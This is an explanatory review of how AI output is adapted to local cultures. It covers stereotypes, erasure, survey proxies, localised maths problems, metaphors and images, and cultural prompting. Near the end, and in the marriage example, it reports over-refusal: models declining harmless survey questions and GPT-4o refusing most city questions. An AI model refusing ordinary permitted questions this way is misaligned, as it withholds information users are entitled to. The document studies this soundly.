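# Adapting AI output to local cultures: stereotypes, suppressed minority views and who chooses the norms

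## What adapting AI output to a culture means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are computer systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. People in many countries use the same few chatbots for schoolwork, letters and advice on private matters. The companies behind these systems, along with governments and researchers, adapt the output to particular places and peoples by translating it, adding instructions about the user's country, training a model further on local material, or blocking answers that local law forbids. Some of this work changes only wording, but some changes what a chatbot advises about marriage or politics, and then the people adapting it have to decide what a culture is and whose account of it to use.

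The software industry uses "localisation" to mean adapting a product to one place, including its language, references, legal limits and sometimes its values. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, use the word more narrowly, for fitting a model's answers to the norms, values and context that the language of the question implies. For example, when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o answered orange, which fits America. When the question mentioned Japan, it answered green, which fits Japan. The model contained the local fact, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it.

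A norm is a shared expectation about how people ought to behave. People can know and follow a norm without agreeing with it. A stereotype is a trait that someone attributes to a person because of the person's group, regardless of the evidence about the individual. It can be true of most of the group but wrong about the person asking the AI.

Erasure means leaving out a group or its views, or describing a society as if they did not exist. It is harder to identify than a stereotype because the evidence is something missing, and every text leaves nearly everything out. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose a six-part definition in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing, the field that builds language software). Their example is a news-summarising program that writes that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". The target of the erasure is the role of the police,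 and the object to examine is the summary. The base knowledge is what the summary ought to reflect, here the original article, so nobody can fault the summary for omitting what the article never contained. The alternative is a better sentence, "police officers shot and killed him". The de-emphasis is the summary's vague wording. The background conditions are a pattern that should not be repeated, here the news media's habit of playing down killings by police.

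Older definitions are looser. Liu and colleagues quote one, "lack of adequate representation", that leaves open what would be adequate. They also criticise a test that compared how often a model names a country when completing "I am from" with that country's share of the world's English speakers, because it is unclear why the two figures should match. Their own definition does not settle such disputes either, but it requires the critic to write down a better answer, which they found earlier papers rarely did.

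### Three claims about "people here"

A sentence about what "people here" do can mean three different things. "Most people here do X" is about behaviour and can be checked by counting. "People here think one ought to do X" is about opinion and can be checked with a survey. "This user does X" is about one person, who is usually the only good source. One of these claims can easily be true when another is false. For example, most people in a town may pay bribes while nearly all of them think it wrong, and the user may be someone who refuses.

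Models and the tests for them blur all three. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test question about the utensils that Chinese people usually use. The right answer includes spoons and forks as well as chopsticks, depending on the context, but a model may offer only chopsticks. On opinion, *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 tests of cultural competence and finds that six treat the majority vote of their annotators, the people who label the data, as the correct answer. A norm that 55 per cent of annotators endorse then counts as the culture's norm. As for individuals, Ronald Braithwaite and Kenneth Resnicow, in the encyclopedia article *Ethnicity and Health*, warn health workers against "ethnic glossing", the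 failure to notice variety within a group. They point out that even African-American teenagers in low-income public housing differ considerably in religiosity, political beliefs and their parents' attitudes.

None of the three claims means "you should do X". Plum and colleagues consider it a weakness that models can recognise another country's values without adjusting their advice to them. That criticism is fair when someone asks how to greet a mother-in-law, but it is much less obvious that a model should turn the local norm into advice when someone asks whether to leave her husband, because that depends on how much moral weight local norms deserve.

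### Surface and deep adaptation

The usual way to describe how far an adaptation goes comes from health campaigns. *Cultural sensitivity in public health* (Resnicow et al., 1999) distinguishes surface structure from deep structure. Adapting surface structure means matching a message to visible features of its audience, such as language, music, food, clothing and familiar places. Adapting deep structure means taking into account the cultural, social, historical, environmental and psychological forces behind the behaviour the campaign is meant to change. According to the paper, surface changes make people more receptive to a message, and deep changes make it matter to them. In a chatbot's answer, names, currency and dialect are part of the surface structure, while values, advice and claims presented as fact are deeper.

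Changing surface details is far easier than changing deeper ones, and most adapters stop there. *Iterative Adaptation of a Maternal Nutrition Videos mHealth Intervention Across Countries* reports changing the food, climate and communities in its videos, but acknowledges hardly touching family structures, economic realities or gender roles. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) found the same tendency in language models, which changed almost nothing but surface details when rewriting mathematics problems. *DIWALI* (2025), which tested adaptation for Indian readers, found that models swapped one item for another and often failed to connect the events of a text into a coherent scene.

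The benefit of deep adaptation is less certain than the theory suggests. Braithwaite and Resnicow cite a trial in which African-American smokers received either a culturally sensitive video or a standard one made for European Americans; six months later, quit rates hardly differed. *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts*, a review of guidance for health workers, calls the distinction between surface and deep adaptation "rather theoretical" and found no guidance paper with a specific method for applying it. The two kinds can also be hard to tell apart. Changing a couple's names in a story seems like a surface change, but it goes deeper if the new names mark one partner as Hindu and the other as Muslim.

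Deep adaptation also requires deciding how to treat a group's beliefs. Braithwaite and Resnicow write that some Hispanics in the United States regard certain illnesses as a punishment from God, and that many African Americans believe the government may be covertly encouraging the spread of HIV. They advise building such beliefs into a message without necessarily accepting or refuting them. Unlike a poster, a chatbot cannot do this for long, because the user may ask whether the belief is true.

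### Where in the system adaptation happens

Adaptation can happen at six points between the raw text and the answer on the screen. One is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Another is hidden instructions, which are text that a company places before the user's question and that the model processes along with it.

| Stage | Who makes the choice | What the user can see |
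|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer, from what other people happened to write | Almost nothing, unless the developer publishes the data |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, or an organisation that retrains an open model | At best a general description |
| Human ratings | Raters, under guidelines that the developer writes | Usually neither the raters nor the guidelines |
| Hidden instructions | The company that runs the chatbot | Nothing, unless the company publishes them or they leak |
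| Profile or location | The user fills in the profile; the company decides how to use it and whether to infer a location | The profile, but rarely its effect on an answer |
| Output filter | The company, sometimes because a law requires it | A refusal or a shortened answer, seldom the rule behind it |

The early stages are the hardest to inspect, and the best measurements come from public data. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million samples for cultural content. It found such content in 65 per cent of the web documents in a collection for initial training, 12 per cent of a fine-tuning set, 18 per cent of a set of rated answers and under 1 per cent of a set that trains reasoning. They describe this as a funnel in which culture drains away. The drop is probably real, but its size is doubtful because they tagged whole documents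 at the first stage and only the users' prompts at the later ones, and longer texts are more likely to include cultural content. Subject matter also explains a good part of the drop, since mathematics makes up 42 per cent of the fine-tuning sample and 89 per cent of the reasoning one. A fine-tuning set that a multilingual community of volunteers wrote by hand reached 68 per cent, so the loss follows from what developers choose to train on.

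Ratings described as "human" may not come from people. UltraFeedback, the rated dataset in that study, contains another AI's judgements. When people do the rating, a few often represent a whole culture. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) objects to black-box "culture-tuned" models and asks developers to publish where the training data came from, which population they were targeting and which groups the tuning disadvantaged.

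Later interventions can be as small as a sentence. Veselovsky and colleagues put "I live in" and a country's name before questions that had both a local and an American answer. Models scored better on English questions with that sentence than on local-language questions without it, usually by more than 10 percentage points, and by 68 for one small model in Bengali. A single local word, such as a dish or a currency, closed most of the gap. But when the researchers had models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts, naming the country made the stories more alike, and another model rated them more stereotyped. The increase in likeness was clear for the smaller Gemma 2 models but too small to distinguish from chance for GPT-4o.

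### One question through the stages

Suppose a woman writes that her parents oppose her marriage to a man of another religion, and asks what to do.

The training text determines which accounts of such marriages the model can draw on. If she lives in Lisbon and writes in Portuguese, many of these accounts will probably be Brazilian, because Brazil accounts for 74 per cent of the Portuguese cultural samples with an identifiable place in the web collection that Sahu and colleagues tagged, and Portugal for only 11 per cent. Fine-tuning then builds in a norm, which depends on whether the developer's sample answers end with "it is your decision" or "speak to an elder in the family". Raters choose between answers of both kinds, and if seven in ten prefer deference to parents, training can push the model towards deference for everybody. A hidden instruction to respect local family values could quickly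 do the same. Her profile may add a country or a religion, and the answer may then be written for someone who shares her parents' faith, though her question gives some reason to doubt that she does. A filter against religious controversy may block the answer altogether.

The answer could report the local norm by telling her that many parents in her country object to such marriages, though others accept them, and explaining what the law allows. That gives her the first two kinds of claim and leaves the decision to her. It could instead recommend the norm by telling her to honour her parents' wishes. "It is your life, marry him" also recommends a norm, that of individual choice, which is closer to the Western default of current models. Or the system could refuse, in which case she learns nothing about the law or her own safety, and cannot tell whether a statute, a company rule or the model's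 training produced the refusal. A model can refuse even without a filter. In tests by Veselovsky and colleagues, GPT-4o declined 64 per cent of questions about cities when the prompt named no country.

An answer can also make a recommendation while appearing only to describe the options. For example, it might list ending the engagement or asking him to convert, without using the word "should", but omit couples who married and each kept their own faith. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, this omission could count as erasure if such couples exist in her country, the model could be expected to reflect that, and leaving them out repeats an older habit of treating them as impossible.

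### The World Values Survey and its stand-ins for culture

AI researchers most often use the World Values Survey to describe what people in a country think. The survey grew out of the European Values Study. Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan and his team started it in 1981, and national teams repeat it about every five years. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 64 countries and societies and more than 80,000 people, according to the International Household Survey Network (IHSN). Its questions are about gender, family, religion, poverty, health, security, tolerance and trust, with newer items on corruption, migration and moral principles. An eighth wave began in January 2024. The University of Michigan's *World Values Survey (WVS)* page lists it as planned for 2024 to 2026, while Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People* gives an expected completion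 date of no later than the end of 2028. Comparisons based on the seventh wave therefore use answers that are four to nine years old.

The survey is meant to represent all adults who have lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their citizenship or language. Most interviews are face to face. A country of more than two million people needs an effective sample of 1,200, meaning one as precise as a simple random sample of that size. Smaller countries need 1,000, and large, diverse ones such as China or Brazil need at least 1,500. In practice, some national samples cover slightly less of the population. South Korea's team left out Jeju Island, which has less than 1 per cent of the population, and New Zealand's drew its sample from the electoral roll, which lists only citizens and permanent residents.

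A sample of 1,200 people is ample for a national average, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, but it gives poor estimates for minorities. A religious group that makes up 3 per cent of the country will supply about 36 respondents, which raises the margin to about 16 points. National teams must translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15 per cent of the population, so a community of 12 per cent may have to answer in another group's language. The survey records what respondents themselves think, which is evidence for the second of the three claims about "people here" but only indirect evidence of how they behave.

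Researchers use survey answers, country and language as proxies for culture because they are convenient. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) describes survey items as standardised, grounded in real populations and easy to compare, but concedes that they remain a proxy. AlKhamissi and colleagues similarly say that surveys appeal to researchers because they scale. Because survey results are sorted by country, researchers end up sorting culture by country too. Language is even more convenient, since every prompt has one and software can detect it automatically. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 375 papers for *CultureMINE* and concluded that the makers of cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies than on established social science frameworks, possibly giving up depth and precision for scale and convenience.

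Critics object to both stand-ins for culture. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that what a group recognises as its culture usually cuts across class and education, so survey statistics miss it. AlKhamissi and colleagues object that states are political creations whose borders enclose many ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, and they fault one test for treating Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture". Counts by Sahu and colleagues suggest that some languages match a single country much better than others. In Amharic, 73 per cent of the cultural samples with an identifiable place concern Ethiopia. In Arabic the leading country, Egypt, accounts for 19 per cent, and in English the United States accounts for 18. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) dealt with the problem by preferring countries whose language is relatively exclusive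 to them, which improves the match between language and country but under-represents places where the match is poor.

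## Rewriting lessons, metaphors and pictures for a local audience

Using a language as a stand-in for a country causes visible mistakes when models rewrite schoolwork. For *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, two researchers at the University of Vermont took 60 English word problems from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school problems that AI developers use to test mathematical reasoning. They told three models from 2025, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to act as a primary-school teacher in a named country, translate each problem and adapt it to the pupils' culture. The versions for India were in Hindi, Punjabi and Bengali, those for Pakistan in Sindhi and Urdu, and those for Italy in Sicilian and Italian. The instructions let the models decide which details to change.

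The researchers then listed the names, foods, currencies, places and practices in the originals and recorded what happened to each one in the 1,260 translations. The model could keep an item, replace it with a local equivalent, make it vaguer, turn it into another kind of thing or drop it. In a Sicilian version of a problem about the tooth fairy, the model changed Sharon to Carmela and dollars to euros but kept the fairy. One person labelled all 6,489 items, and a second labelled a 15 per cent sample and gave the same label 91 per cent of the time. Neither knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, so they relied on translations back into English and asked colleagues about doubtful cases. The researchers did not judge whether replacements were appropriate or test the problems on pupils.

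The models gave 96 per cent of the people local names and replaced 94 per cent of the currency names. They nearly always kept roles such as "student" and events such as weddings. They also kept "third-graders", although Pakistani schools say "Class 3" and Indian ones "Standard 3". The researchers count this as a failure to adapt deeper structures, which seems overstated, since a child in Class 3 can probably work out what a third-grader is. The egg hunt in the paper's title is better evidence of such a failure. In the Urdu and Sindhi versions for Pakistani pupils, models replaced Easter with Eid but kept the egg hunt, which is not part of Eid.

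Bengali is spoken in both India and Bangladesh. The instructions specified India, but 77 of the 101 currency references in Bengali were to the Bangladeshi taka. One version replaced a Western song with Bangladesh's national anthem. The Hindi versions always used Indian rupees.

All three models made the same kind of change to an item in 62.5 per cent of cases, but used the same wording in only 33.5 per cent. These differences in wording need not be a fault, because Giulia, Sofia and Chiara are all reasonable Italian replacements for Sarah. The greater worry is that each model repeatedly used a small set of replacements. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each value's share of the list. Eight names that appear equally often score 3 bits, and four score 2 bits. Variety fell in all 21 combinations of language and model. The average loss was only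 0.21 bits because many categories hardly changed, but personal names lost 2.64 bits, equivalent to cutting the number of equally common names to about a sixth.

### Three pumpkins in Nigeria

Suppose Sarah buys three pumpkins at 4 dollars each, and a teacher in Nigeria asks a model for a local version of the problem.

A model adapting a problem about Sarah for Nigerian pupils has to choose a new name. Chinedu is Igbo, Tunde is Yoruba, and Musa suggests a Muslim, probably from the north. Blessing isn't tied to one ethnic group but suggests a Christian from the south. One problem about Chinedu does no harm, but if the model keeps choosing from the same few names, most of the characters in a workbook may come from one group, and pupils from other groups may notice.

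The model may also replace the pumpkins with jollof rice, the dish foreigners most associate with Nigeria. Nigerians grow and eat pumpkins, so this detail needs no change.

The price is harder to get right. The figures below assume 1,500 naira to the dollar and an invented market price.

| Version | Sum | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 dollars each | 3 × 4 = 12 | One multiplication fact |
| 4 naira each | 3 × 4 = 12 | Same sum, absurd price |
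| 6,000 naira each, by conversion | 3 × 6,000 = 18,000 | Needs place value |
| 1,750 naira each, as at a market | 3 × 1,750 = 5,250 | Needs carrying as well |

The most realistic version is therefore the hardest, and may not help a class that is still learning its three times table. A teacher could set the price at 4,000 naira, which leaves 3 × 4 with three zeros to add, or drop money and ask about three baskets of four pumpkins. The labels in the Vermont study would not show this difference, since all three naira versions count as a local currency. There is also little research on how much such changes affect difficulty. *Word problems*, a review of what makes these exercises hard, found that wording and numbers both matter but that few studies vary the two systematically.

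A model that marks the answers may also make mistakes. *Bridging the Culture Gap* (2025) reports that models often get a problem wrong when its names or currencies change, even if its structure stays the same. For *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (2025), researchers rewrote GSM8K problems for five other settings and checked that the mathematics was unchanged. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 74 per cent of the American versions but 49 per cent of the Japanese ones. With a different prompt, it solved 75 and 71 per cent, so most of the original gap came from the prompt.

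### Metaphors for five cultures

Writing a metaphor gives a model more freedom than rewriting an arithmetic problem, so it is a better test of whether the idea changes along with the details. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." for five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom). They did this for the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil, and also with no culture named, collecting 20 answers for each combination, 600 in all. Every answer was in English, and the prompt told the model to avoid tourist clichés and shallow stereotypes.

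To measure variety, they turned each metaphor into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the average distance between the 20 answers. Zero would mean that all 20 were the same. For metaphors about death, the average was 0.191 with no culture named, but 0.066 for India and 0.076 for China. Seventeen of the 20 answers for India described a clay pot that breaks and lets the air inside rejoin the sky, an image from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. Most of the answers for China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. But metaphors for success in India ranged from stepwells to handwoven cloth to musical training, and were about as varied as those with no culture named.

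Chang and colleagues conclude that the model often adds local expressions to a dominant, mainly Western framework. Their evidence for this is mixed. The clay pot seems to involve a different idea of the self, in which a person was never truly separate from the rest of the world. But the model uses one philosophical school to represent all of India, including its Muslims and Christians. Alternatively, the pot and the leaf could both be local versions of the same idea, that death is a return. Distances between embeddings cannot show which reading is right because they reflect both the image and the idea. People would have to read the metaphors and sort them by meaning.

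The test for a Western default is also less decisive than the conclusion suggests. In 20 comparisons, the researchers checked whether the answers with no culture named were closer to the American answers or to another country's. Six comparisons favoured the United States, and three of those concerned death. Two favoured another country (Japan for success and Brazil for freedom), and 12 showed no clear difference. All the results come from one model.

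### Pictures and national clichés

Film studios adapted pictures to different countries long before AI could. In the Japanese version of *Inside Out*, the vegetable a child refuses to eat is bell pepper instead of broccoli, because Japanese children are supposed to dislike peppers. *An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?* (Khanuja, Ramamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) tried three ways to automate such changes for seven countries. The first told an image editor to make the picture relevant to the country. The second used a language model to adapt a written description of the picture, then edited the picture to match. The third used the adapted description to search for an existing image on that country's websites.

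People from each country rated the results. To count as a success, an image had to change visibly, stay in the same category, such as food, and look more local than the original. The best method succeeded with 5 per cent of simple images for Nigeria and 30 per cent for Japan. For Portugal, no method succeeded with any worksheet or story illustration. Direct editing sometimes just added the colours of the national flag. Image generators have improved enormously since then, so these figures are out of date, but newer tools still use flags to signal a country.

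*Exposing Blindspots* (2025), which tested newer open models on six countries, again found flag overlays and changes of colour palette. Scenes from countries other than the United States often looked like paintings, while American scenes stayed photographic. Pictures requested without naming a country resembled the American ones about as closely as pictures of China resembled pictures of Korea. The researchers also had the models edit pictures five times in a row to represent a country better. An automatic score for how well the picture matched the request held steady or rose, but ratings from people native to the country fell sharply. Those ratings averaged cultural accuracy with image quality, so some of the fall may be due to repeated editing degrading the image.

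Some clichés enter before the picture is made, when a language model expands or translates the user's request. Commercial image generators usually include this step, and users of the websites typically cannot see it or switch it off. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected the rewritten requests from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and from Google's Imagen 4. They sent each of 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", first in English with no place named, and then with a place name in a local language, for 31 combinations of place and language.

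Rewritten requests about Mexico included sombreros, mariachis and cactuses, and those about Egypt included pyramids and sphinxes. Those about Finland included snow, pine and birch, even when the subject was advertising or politics. Snow is reasonable in a Finnish winter landscape, but it has little to do with a political meeting. Urman and colleagues emphasise the treatment of non-Western places, yet by their own measure the vocabulary was narrowest and most repetitive for Swiss and Nordic settings. For these, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77 to 96 per cent of the rewritten requests. Requests that named the United States stayed closest to those that named no place.

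To test whether the rewriting causes clichés in the pictures, the researchers gave original and rewritten requests to two open image generators that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures only with the rewritten requests, as did cobblestones and pubs for Britain. India was a partial exception, because bindis and dhotis appeared even with the original wording. This is good evidence that the rewriting causes clichés, though the main test covered only four English-speaking countries and one system's rewriting step. Removing that step would not remove every cliché. Across the three commercial systems, 33 to 46 per cent of the features that made a country's pictures distinctive were already distinctive in the rewritten text, so the image models probably supplied many of the others.

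The language of a prompt can be enough to produce a stereotype. *SoS* (2026) reports that one image generator put trees in more than 68 per cent of the pictures it made from prompts written in Finnish. In *Culture in Action* (2025), the most common exaggerations in pictures of Brazilians eating were rainforests, too many Brazilian flags, and favelas (poor informal settlements). Raters in that study found more exaggeration in pictures of the Global South than in pictures of the Global North.

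People differ in whether they object to clichés about their country. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Swiss raters noticed the stereotypes but accepted them as the idealised Switzerland that the country promotes, partly to attract tourists. Ugandan raters thought stereotypes of Uganda could damage its tourism. Even a careful count of clichés does not measure this difference in harm.

### Whether adapted material works better

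There are good reasons to adapt material despite these failures. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* argues that a pupil has to picture the situation in a word problem before doing the sum. Pupils who have to work out what a tooth fairy is have less effort left for the arithmetic. Unfamiliar material can also make pupils feel that it was written for someone else, and research links a sense of not belonging to lower motivation and achievement. The paper cites a 2026 experiment by Ntumi and colleagues in which unfamiliar settings increased pupils' mental effort, while familiar ones made problems clearer and more engaging. The argument about effort supports replacing only what pupils do not know, so it is no reason to remove the pumpkins from the Nigerian problem.

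Health researchers have measured the benefits more thoroughly. *Effects of Cultural Tailoring on Persuasion in Cancer Communication*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), combined 58 comparisons with 30,006 participants. Tailored messages were slightly more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.12. If half of all participants were persuaded, a correlation of that size would mean about 56 per cent of those who got a tailored message were persuaded, compared with 44 per cent of the others. Messages that drew on a group's values, norms and religious beliefs worked significantly better than those that changed surface features such as language and diet. Models mostly make surface changes, so they may be better at the less effective kind of adaptation.

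Evidence from treatment is less clear on that point. *Promising Directions*, a review of culturally adapted support for people with advanced cancer, found that deep and surface changes together improved quality of life more than surface changes alone, but did no better on other outcomes.

Treatment studies usually report the difference between two groups in standard deviations, written *d* or *g*. *The cultural adaptation of Western trauma interventions for Indigenous peoples experiencing trauma* cites an early meta-analysis of 76 studies of adapted mental health care that found a *d* of 0.45, which means the average person in the adapted treatment did better than about two thirds of the comparison group. It also cites later reviews with figures from 0.23 to 0.75.

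Measuring how much adaptation helps requires comparing the adapted version with the standard one. *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 trials of an adapted talking therapy, with 4,787 participants. Anxiety fell by 0.86 standard deviations more than in the comparison groups, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.07 to 1.66, and the effect on depression was not statistically significant. Twelve of the trials compared the therapy with usual care or a waiting list, so they show that the therapy as a whole helped with anxiety, but not how much the adaptation contributed. According to *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring*, a paper on family therapy for Asian Americans, only a handful of studies have found the adapted therapy more effective than the standard version.

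These effect sizes are a poor guide to what AI-made material would achieve. The cancer-message trials predate chatbots that could write such messages, and Wakif and colleagues searched for trials in October 2022 and excluded digital formats. Researchers have only recently begun comparable tests with AI. *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials* (Han, Shi and Dai, 2026) compared original leaflets about jaw disorders with versions rewritten by Claude Opus 4.6, by clinicians and by both together. Assessors who did not know how each version had been produced rated the leaflets on qualities including accuracy and cultural adaptability. The study did not measure the leaflets' effect on readers' health.

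Simenec, Ibrahim and Ferguson (2026), in *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads*, ran a randomised test with 230 Somali American adolescents in Minnesota. Each watched a one-minute video promoting an online programme about food and advertising, either tailored to Somali American teenagers or resembling the health messages they usually see. They then rated how relevant and likeable the video was and whether they intended to use the programme. The researchers made both kinds of video with ChatGPT and the video tool CapCut, so the comparison tests the effect of tailoring and cannot show whether AI tailors as well as people do. The tailoring also relied heavily on people, with themes drawn from focus groups with Somali American adolescents and a team of five Somali Americans helping with the scripts and with the characters' skin tone, voices and clothing.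 By contrast, the teacher's request in the Vermont study gave the models only a country and a language.

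## Asking a model to answer as a person from a given country

Cultural prompting means instructing a model to answer as a person from a named country or culture would. Anyone can do this in one sentence, with no training data, but the name is the only information the instruction gives the model about the culture. The argument for it is that a model without such an instruction still favours somebody's values, since even telling a woman to marry whom she likes recommends a norm. A developer who adds no instruction is therefore also choosing a culture, the one that the training data and the raters happened to produce.

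*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) looked for such a lean in personal advice. The researcher put ten dilemmas, about matters such as arranged marriage, duty to parents and authority at work, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users in ten countries. Two other language models rated each of the 840 answers from 1 (most collectivist) to 5 (most individualist). The researcher then subtracted the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, converted to the same scale. Overall, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, with gaps of 0.82 for India and 1.85 for Nigeria. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points less individualist than its survey answers, probably because the models rely on an old image of Japan as group-minded.

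These sizes are rough. A rating of advice about arranged marriage and a national average on divorce measure different things, even on the same scale, and the two AI raters agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58). The Nigerian prompts were all in English, so about a third of them seem to have contained no sign of where the user lived. Individualist advice is not wrong just because a survey majority would disagree with it. The direction is more believable than the sizes, since all three models leaned the same way.

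A model's Western lean can also spread to what people write themselves. In an experiment with 118 Indian and American participants, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that AI suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles and raised the Americans' productivity more than the Indians'. Even a faithful translation can change a model's answer. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that models judged a friend's depression to be more severe when the same account was in English rather than Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist.

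### Where the default lies

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known measurement of the default, which the team later extended to models up to GPT-4o. It uses the Inglehart–Welzel map, which condenses a country's average answers to ten survey questions, on topics such as happiness, trust, God, abortion and national pride, into two scores. One score runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The distance between two points on the map is the straight-line distance, √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

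Tao and colleagues put the ten questions in English to five GPT models, telling each to respond as "an average human being". To reduce the effect of wording, they averaged over ten versions of that phrase for every model except GPT-3. They compared the results with survey data from 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o came closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands, and was farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). Its answers were factually wrong as well as skewed in values, because the average human being does not answer as Finns do. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they varied more on the scale from traditional to secular values.

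For cultural prompting, the researchers changed the description to an average human being "born in" a country and "living in" it. GPT-4o's average distance from the survey data fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The prompt helped with 76 of the 107 places for GPT-4o and 87 for GPT-4 Turbo. Across the three newest models, it made no improvement or made things worse for 19 to 29 per cent of places. The averages hide very large changes in both directions:

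| Place | GPT-4o's distance without a country | With the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

When GPT-4o was told to answer as a Finn, its answers were about as far from Finnish values as its answers without such a prompt were from those of the average country. This distance doesn't show whether the model exaggerated Finnish values or moved away from them. Either way, a company that added the user's country to every prompt would have worsened the match in some of the countries where it had been best.

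The finding holds for other companies' models. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* repeated the test on five models from Meta, Google and OpenAI that anyone can download. Asking the models to answer as a person from a given country reduced their average distances from between 2.2 and 3.2 to between 1.0 and 2.0. The researchers also had software search for better instructions, which reduced the distance further for four of the five models. They tested the new instructions on countries not used in the search, but with the same ten questions, so the improvement may not extend much beyond the questionnaire.

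### Newer models and a different yardstick

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models: GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and V3.1. They used social psychologist Geert Hofstede's 24-question survey, which scores a culture on six dimensions, such as individualism, acceptance of unequal power and avoidance of uncertainty. They collected 50 sets of answers from each model for each of six countries, and 50 more with no country named. A model's distance from a country was the sum of the six absolute differences between their scores. They called a match strong if this distance was under 90, an average of less than 15 points per dimension.

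When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models came closest to the United States. DeepSeek V3.1 was the closest, at 52 points. Both DeepSeek models were farther from China than from any other country tested. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran.

Naming a country reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models but increased it by 27 per cent for Llama 3.1. No model reached a strong match with China. The prompt for France increased the combined distance from France by 14 per cent. When told to answer as a French person, all eight models gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of France, by an average of 72 points. For Iran, the combined distance rose slightly.

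This test is weaker evidence of an American default than the title suggests. The only Western countries in it were the United States and France, so a model with Finnish or British values might also have appeared American. The scores also depend heavily on single questions. Individualism, for example, is 35(*m*₄ − *m*₁) + 35(*m*₉ − *m*₆) + *C*, where each *m* is the average answer to one question on a five-point scale and *C* is a constant that centres the scores. If a model's average answer to one of these questions moves one step, its score changes by 35 points, more than twice the limit for a strong match. Luther and Brown themselves found that one or two questions accounted for most of the differences in each dimension.

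The wording of the request also affects how closely a model's answers match survey answers from a given country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, in seven languages and for 13 countries. They compared three wordings: "I am from Kenya", "answer as if you are from Kenya" and "how do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" GPT-5.4's answers initially differed from the survey answers by about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first wording cut this gap by 0.007, the second by 0.031 and the third by 0.073. The third also worked best for Gemini and Qwen, while Claude improved by about 0.02 with each. Using the local language without naming a country barely helped, or made the match worse.

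No model could have closed the whole gap, because each gave one answer per question and one answer cannot match a population that disagrees. The reduction of 0.073 is therefore better than it may sound. The gains were greatest on religion and smallest on trust in institutions and on democracy. They were also small for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the default needed little correction. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the models' picture of countries that differ sharply from the English-speaking default is "coarse but directionally useful".

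### Answers that safety training may hold back

A model may have the information and still give answers that match poorly. Developers train models to decline some questions about sensitive subjects. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) examined whether this training also blocks accurate answers about the Middle East and North Africa, an effect they call the "alignment veto". They tested 26 models on 864 survey questions for 16 countries, and sorted the questions by how likely safety training was to affect them. The sensitive group had 29 questions, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Models that had completed the full training refused 23.9 per cent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 per cent of the harmless ones.

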